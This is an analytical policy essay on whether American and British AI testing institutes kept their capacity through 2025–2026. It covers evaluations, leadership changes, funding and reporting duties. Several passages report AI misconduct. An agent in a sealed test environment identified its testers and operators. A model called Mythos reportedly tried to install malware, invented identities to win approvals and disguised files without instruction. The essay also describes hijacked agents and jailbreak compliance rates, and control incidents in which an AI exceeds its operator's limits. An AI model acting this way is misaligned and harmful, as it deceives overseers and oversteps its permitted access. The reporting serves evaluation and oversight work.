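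NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, and the AI institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. Kelly wrote that no other group in the US government matched the AI institute's technical skill.

The institute survived, however many people NIST eventually dismissed. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, and in June 2025 he renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The table summarises its work before and after the change, as described in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

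| Area of work | Under the old name | Under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Defining AI risks and ways to reduce them | Voluntary standards and guidance, with more attention to commercial potential |
| Testing with companies | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Synthetic content | Watermarks to tell it from real content | Not among the announced priorities |
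| Other countries | Talks with allies on fair conditions for companies | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |

Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. The institute kept its testing and voluntary agreements almost intact. Its purpose changed more, because it now had to promote American technology abroad as well as look for faults in American models.

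The administration then gave the institute more work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the institute was to study Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate", publish the results, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. NIST and the institute were also to work with industry on including AI in incident response standards, according to a passage of the plan quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by NIST and institute staff.

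### What the DeepSeek evaluation involved

The institute published its first large study of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public. The institute built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

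The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and hacking tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was larger. In one set of tests, the evaluators gave AI agents an ordinary job and then tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

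The evaluators also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's training to refuse. With it, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

A team that had lost its expertise could not have produced the DeepSeek report. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the institute needed no cooperation from the company, and the results suited the administration. Lutnick announced that the report showed American AI "dominates". One of the four American models cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but that doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. A report that embarrassed an American company would be better evidence that the institute can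 publish what it finds.

### Leadership and agreements in 2026

In March 2026 the institute's chief of staff presented five areas of focus: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign conditions for adopting American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The list does not explicitly include looking for dangerous abilities in American models, though secure deployment could cover it.

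The institute's work was broader than the list. That May, NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models. NIST also said the institute had agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase.

The institute's leadership was much less stable. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says officials acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over within weeks and resigned in July. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report that officials had always meant his appointment to be temporary, which makes his short tenure weaker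 evidence of turmoil. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

None of this stopped the testing. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that its evaluations and research were continuing as they had under Biden. But a vacancy at the top does damage because it leaves nobody with the standing to speak for the testers when ministers and company bosses are deciding what to do about a model. Burns's removal may also hurt recruitment, since experts who have seen a director dismissed over a former employer have good reason to stay in industry.

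On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the department removed the announcement of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

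*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, says the White House ordered the removal of the public record of the agreements while it was finishing an executive order on AI. Neither the Journal nor Transformer reports that the agreements themselves ended.

### The order to stop publishing

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, directing the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack. These officials also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. This account comes from a 26 June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

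About a week after the signing, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The institute kept testing models internally. According to the Journal's sources, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials but not the institute in its section on AI threats.

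Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible. He accepted in his letter that the NSA should have a large part in testing, but argued that published findings help outside researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Democrats also pressed the administration in August. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) describes a letter from five senators about the government's unclear standards for judging a model's risk to national security. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the removal of the directors, the missing agreements and the halt in publication.

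The institute published at least some research in 2026, although AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a news story from November, says it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's website carries CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July, about three weeks after the Chinese model came out. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of an Anthropic model from February.

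Two weeks later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared seven days after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the date by which the company planned to publish the weights, so a warning could still be useful.

The testers first used a benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack, passing a series of milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

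In the second test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The report states the limits of these results. The simulated network has no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, so they gave their estimate of its overall hacking ability a wider margin of error. In the retained-capacity test, technical expertise means this sort of judgement.

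The comparison also shows that access continued after the May announcement was removed. The testers ran closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which only the developers can arrange, so at least one of the two institutes must still have had the developers' cooperation. It could have been only the British institute, and a joint report can't show how much either team would have managed alone.

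However, the institute published selectively after June. Both assessments were of Chinese models. Khanna cited reports that it had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in such models, a task set by the administration's own action plan. Its other publications have mostly been guidance. According to NIST, it is taking comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until February 2027.

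The October guidance on incidents, the more important of these documents, sets out ten voluntary practices from the institute, the NSA and CISA for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that its central distinction is between ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which somebody attacks a computer system, and "control incidents", in which the AI system itself causes the trouble by taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An action that an outsider tricked the agent into taking doesn't count as a control incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the guidance draws on the institute's experience of testing frontier models securely, which suggests that other agencies still use its staff's expertise.

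### Closer to the White House

By October the institute had its third name since 2023, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed an executive order that required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The functions NIST lists on the institute's website still include voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The institute therefore formally kept its main job, although the June order had assigned the classified work on hacking elsewhere.

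A change in who directs the staff would matter more than the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. In November, two former officials told AP that institute staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same step at different stages.

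Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Their concern has some basis, since Cairncross was among the officials who told the institute to stop publishing, and the White House removed a director because of a previous employer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to be handled through executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

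Other observers expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The institute's small part in the June decisions also supports this view, since officials would find it harder to overlook testers who work near them than testers in another department.

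The dates weaken the optimistic reading. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, in about April. If so, the institute lost its announcement, its freedom to publish and much of its say over the June decisions after that invitation. Closer ties to the White House have not visibly brought it more money either. The institute is also small, so if three of its senior people spend their days at the White House, someone else has to supervise the tests.

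Neither Reuters nor AP reports that anyone has changed a finding. So far, critics and supporters have described opportunities for interference and influence, respectively. The most informative evidence would be a case in which the institute reported a serious flaw in an important American model and outsiders could see how the White House responded.

### Money, staff and H.R. 9363

The institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that the institute can spend over two years. The loan helps with computing costs but is a poor way to fund permanent posts.

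Transformer's only staffing figure is that the British institute employs more than three times as many people as the American one. As a rough estimate, if each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for only 40 American staff and leave nothing for computers. AP also reports that staff have left, but not how many.

A constant budget means shrinking capacity if the work grows, and it has grown a great deal. The institute now has agreements with five leading American developers, up from two in 2024, and also has to keep up with Chinese models. Testing has become harder as well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Testers used to check whether the booking was correct, but an agent can make a serious mistake along the way even if the booking is correct, so they now have to examine every step.

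H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the institute into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs about $100 million a year. He proposed that figure in committee and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer also reports that House rules kept the bill from authorising more than the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

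Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the institute should recruit such experts for "tours of duty", and agreed that it needed more resources.

At the time of that hearing, the full House had not yet voted on the bill. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, Congress must separately appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

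The bill would improve the institute's legal position more than its daily work. If the institute had a statutory basis, Freeman and Jacobs's objection to structural deregulation would fully apply. But listing the institute's functions in a statute would not prevent the White House from choosing its director or withholding a report, so Congress would have to add protections against both.

### The result under each element

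The table applies the test to the institute as it stood in late 2026.

| Element | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | A mandate but no statute, a flat budget and an acting director | A small team that never stopped testing |
| Technical expertise | Broad duties to write guidance and advise other agencies | Skilled reports and guidance, but little visible effect on the June decisions |
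| Incident reporting | Voluntary practices since October 2026 | Dependent on what developers choose to share |
| Information-gathering powers | None of its own | Access by agreement, apparently still generous |

The institute kept its evaluators and expertise, which counts in the administration's favour because many people expected neither to last beyond February 2025. The institute never had the power to compel information, so it could not lose that power. The gaps in the table's last two rows come from the repeal of the Biden order and the lapse of the Defense Production Act, neither of which the institute controlled.

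On a strict reading, the United States therefore fails the test for reasons that have little to do with its testing institute. On a looser reading, which requires only that the government can still understand frontier models, it passes, though only narrowly on staffing. However, according to Transformer, the OpenAI and Anthropic safety documents that credit British testers with finding vulnerabilities list none found by the American institute. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Americans found less or reported privately what the British allowed the companies to publish.

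The test applies to the whole government, not just the institute. The NSA now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the October guidance. If it has hired capable evaluators, American capacity to judge hacking risks may have grown while the institute's influence shrank. Capacity would then have moved from a civilian agency to a secret one, which would not count as a loss under the four elements. This would be less reassuring for biology and chemistry, which fall within the institute's remit but outside the classified process that Budd describes.

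### Whether independence and publication belong in the test

Most of what went wrong for the institute in 2026 falls outside the four elements. It lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish, and it may be losing its independence from the White House. A test that ignores these problems could show no change.

Independence has the better claim to a place in the test, provided it means only the freedom to report results unaltered. Suppose the institute finds that a new model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and the president allows its release anyway. That might be a terrible decision, but the government made it knowing the risk, and voters can hold the president responsible. Now suppose an official has the finding toned down before it reaches the president. The institute still has the same evaluators and budget, but the government no longer knows what its own experts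 know. Evaluation staff count towards capacity because they tell the government the truth about models, so this freedom should be part of the test. Elected officials can reasonably keep the power to set the institute's priorities and to decide what happens to a model.

Publication is harder to justify as a requirement. A government can learn from a secret report, and some findings should stay secret, such as the details of a working attack. Companies may also share more with testers who promise not to publish. If the test included publication as a fifth element, intelligence agencies that understand AI very well would fail it.

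Nobody outside the executive branch can apply the test unless the institute publishes some of its findings. The DeepSeek and Kimi K3 reports are the main reason to believe that the institute's skill survived, and no comparable public report exists for the American models it has tested since June. A reasonable minimum would be for the institute to give its full results to the relevant committees of Congress and publish a summary once a model's developer has had time to fix the flaws. Joint tests offer a further check, because when British and American evaluators run the same tests on the same model, an official in Washington who wanted to alter the result would have to explain the change to the British government, which also holds the data.

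## Did the UK institute keep its capacity after 2025?

Britain is an awkward case for the retained-capacity test because it had no binding rules on frontier models to relax. Successive governments chose not to pass any while they built up a testing body. The state's scope hardly moved on Fukuyama's graph, while its strength grew. The remaining question is whether that strength survived the institute's renaming and the closure of its parent department in July 2026.

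### What the new remit left out

Ten days after the institute became the AI Security Institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on security risks and crime. It would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed".

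The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that his department dealt with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias in AI systems, and its AI assurance work, which promotes safe and responsible use of AI across the economy. The institute's remit still included risks from the models themselves. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that harm might come from AI systems as well as from people who misuse them.

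Ministers played down the change. According to the UK government, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But in a November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government had promised that the institute would explore every risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

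If Hogarth is right, the institute dropped a stated aim that it had never seriously pursued, and little capacity disappeared. If the press release accurately describes the team's work, Britain lost some capacity. A narrower remit may even improve the work that remains, but a biologist who can judge a test about toxins can't necessarily judge whether a model treats job applicants fairly. For the risks left out, retained capacity depends on whether anyone in government can still examine a frontier model for bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge doesn't settle that, because supporting remedies for bias is different from testing the newest models for it. The department that Kyle said would handle the subject has since closed.

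The loss of capacity was probably still modest. Researchers can look for bias in the product that anyone can buy, whereas testing for help with weapons usually takes special access from the developer. Universities and other regulators could therefore do much of the work on bias, and a government that changed its mind could restart it fairly quickly. Dropping research on loss of control would have reduced capacity more, because far fewer people outside the companies can study it. The AI Security Institute also kept some interest in AI's social effects, and published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

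### Money, staff and findings

In its annual report of July 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The department's research budget for the four years from April 2026 includes £240 million for the institute, or £60 million a year if spent evenly. The latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which does not give the institute's share.

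In November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It had spent part of the previous year under an interim director, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, Transformer reports. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) says that Leung would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute, where she is chief technology officer. This gave the institute's testers direct access to the prime minister through Leung, but less of her time.

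Closing the parent department could have done more damage. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his government broke up DSIT and created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. The reorganisation did not visibly interrupt the institute's testing. In early September the Cabinet Office said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

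The institute's publications are better evidence of its skill than its headcount is. When it compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can treat this gap as a rough deadline, since an ability now restricted by a developer's safeguards may be available to anyone about half a year later.

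In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published an experiment in which its engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed environment on the institute's research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. The institute appears to have real freedom to report what it finds, since it published a result that embarrassed its own engineers. It has also published its assessment of an American model, Claude Mythos Preview, which did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

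Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged some of them in their safety documents. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that during a test in the summer of 2026, the model Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless, all without being told to. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

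Other testers rely on the institute's expertise too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, run evaluations with Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute for testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. De Zoete told a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

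Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had also helped stop the US institute from publishing in June. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, although the British had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

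The administration reversed the request 17 days after it became public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

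During those 17 days the institute still had its staff, budget and expertise, but its evaluators risked losing access to the models they most needed to see. Applying the retained-capacity test by counting evaluators would not have revealed that risk.

A British law compelling access might not have solved the problem. The companies would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a request from their own government, which had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but the companies might then release their models there later or not at all.

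In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) supports that worry with research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The higher EU rate is consistent with Smith's view that regulation slows access, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must account for much of the delay.

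### The two institutes compared

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | About £60 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by July 2026 |
| Leadership | An acting director who also runs NIST | Two directors |
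| Publication | Selective since June 2026 | Continuing, and covers American models |
| Basis in statute | None | None |
| Power to compel access | None | None |

British funding can be about six, eight or ten times American funding, depending on what one counts. Transformer's "almost six times" uses the American figure of $15 million, which includes the loan. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, a little over five times that figure and eight times the $10 million that Congress appropriates. A ratio of ten would need British funding of about £75 million a year, which the institute would reach if the latest Budget gave it an extra £15 million annually.

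The gap looks much smaller in the testing figures, but those figures measure different things. One model may go through several evaluations, and a short automated test counts the same as a programme lasting weeks.

Britain is clearly ahead of the United States on evaluation staff and technical expertise. But it does not require AI developers to report incidents and has no power to compel access, so it fails a strict version of the test, as the United States does. The United States once required developers to submit reports but dropped the requirement, while Britain never had one. Because the test measures what a government keeps, it would record a loss only for the United States, even though both governments now depend on what companies volunteer. A comparison between countries therefore needs to cover current capacity as well as losses.

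### The promised frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, said only that ministers would "seek to establish" suitable laws.

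For a while a bill looked likely. The government told the Commons science committee that it would soon consult on binding rules and give the institute a statutory basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers.

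Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* reported that neither the bill nor the consultation had appeared by March 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Burnham by September. It described Labour MP Alex Sobel's backbench bill to ban superintelligence as unlikely to advance without government support.

Some of what the missing frontier AI bill might have done has moved into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as energy and health. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith describes a clause tabled that month in much stronger terms, saying it would let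 ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and penalise those that refused. If that reading is correct and Parliament passes the clause, Britain will gain the power to gather information from AI developers without a frontier AI bill.

ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in the ministers' announcement of their plans. Polo also said that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including gaps in powers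 over access to models and powers to halt their deployment.

The government had still not passed the cyber bill on 30 November, when Burnham gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. He quoted a letter in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety techniques. Burnham asked for the letter to be published that afternoon, so the institute's warning reached the prime minister, Parliament and the public almost at once. He responded by setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, seeking an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027 and asking companies to be transparent. In the worked example's terms, British officials now hear warnings quickly, but the probability that they would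 act against a developer's wishes is unknown.

### The AI Growth Lab

The proposed AI Growth Lab is closer to the situation the test describes, because it would suspend some existing rules for AI products while officials supervised the results. The government says the lab requires an act of Parliament, and in March 2026 Computer Weekly reported no sign that one was coming in the next session.

Britain has done something similar with financial technology through a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company try a product under relaxed rules and monitors the results. Computer Weekly reports that just under 100 jurisdictions have copied the British sandbox.

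An exemption of this kind gives officials bargaining power that the AI Security Institute lacks. A company that wants relief from a rule has good reason to accept conditions, so the regulator can require incident reports and access to records in return. If the product does harm, the regulator can end the exemption, and the original rule applies again without a new law. Incident reporting and information-gathering powers could therefore be stronger during the exemption than before it.

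Staff and expertise would be harder to secure. The Tony Blair Institute finds that many British regulators lack resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI. The AI Security Institute's evaluators could help with methods, but they specialise in the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models. A lab that relaxed a rule for medical software would need people who could tell whether the software was missing tumours.

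## Do reporting duties and information powers survive when rules are relaxed?

An evaluator can keep testing models after the government repeals the rule she enforced, but a duty to report is itself a rule, so it ends when the government repeals it. The legal power behind the duty may remain, because agencies often create reporting duties under a wider power to demand information. An agency that keeps this power can bring the duty back without asking the legislature.

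### The federal proposal of 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. The duty would have applied to anyone in the United States who planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a certain size (Federal Register, 2024). The company would email BIS and then have 30 days to answer the questions BIS sent back. Those questions had to cover the company's training plans, its ownership and protection of the model's weights, and its red-team test results. BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

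BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for the five that Winter and Bullock expected, which is roughly half of one employee's working year. Winter and Bullock's description of the rule as an email every few months therefore understates the work, since the email only began the exchange. The cost would still have been trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

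BIS could require companies to provide information without the new rule. In January 2024, it had used the Defense Production Act to send a mandatory survey to the companies it knew were developing such models. The act also lets officials issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the government abandoned the quarterly reports, but it could still have sent another survey until the act lapsed that September.

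### Audits that report to the board

The federal government has since relied on voluntary arrangements. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to King & Spalding, a law firm. The White House said on social media that this was not oversight of AI models, which it said would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Forlini (2026) reported that in August the White House invited several companies to review a draft of its framework for vetting models but had no plans to publish the framework.

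On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each frontier developer should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
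2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers.

The reports go no further than the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

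*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement. The following Sunday he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes a body that coordinates the government's work and its dealings with companies and the public, which is a different job from reading audit reports.

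The accord may still help a future regulator. Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", so the president's support for them was a real change. Audits also produce written assessments of companies' controls, which an agency with subpoena power can demand. But for now, the accord gives the government only the information companies choose to share, so it does not restore the reporting element of the retained-capacity test.

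### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The same administration treated automated vehicles differently. Since 2021 an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. NHTSA relaxed the order with effect from 16 June 2025 but kept it in force. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

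| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within one day and update on the tenth | Report within five days and update only with new information |
| Air bag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days for both kinds of system | Report within five days for automated driving systems only |
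| Less serious crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the vehicle struck something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| Month without a crash | Report that there was none | No report |
| Crash involving two companies' products | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the changes cut the burden by 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. But NHTSA no longer receives reports of a Level 2 car being towed after a crash in which no air bag deployed and nobody was struck or taken to hospital. It also misses minor collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi, although it accepts that automated technology can contribute to these. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, welcomed the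 decision to keep the order but objected to the exemptions and to the lack of meaningful action against companies that underreport.

NHTSA had a good basis for deciding which reporting requirements to drop, because its staff had read thousands of crash reports since 2021 and knew which kinds had led to investigations. An agency without those reports would have had to guess. NHTSA also kept the reporting requirement for Level 2 systems, despite a commenter's request to end it, because those reports had informed many investigations.

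The legal power behind the order did not change. Under a federal vehicle safety statute, NHTSA can require anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. According to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The agency can therefore ask for more detail about any crash that looks suspicious, and could widen the order again if it found it had cut too much.

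This is the clearest American example of deregulation that left state capacity intact. Carmakers and robotaxi companies still spend almost four times as many hours on crash reports as BIS expected frontier developers to spend on reports under the abandoned AI proposal, so the proposal would have been a comparatively light burden.

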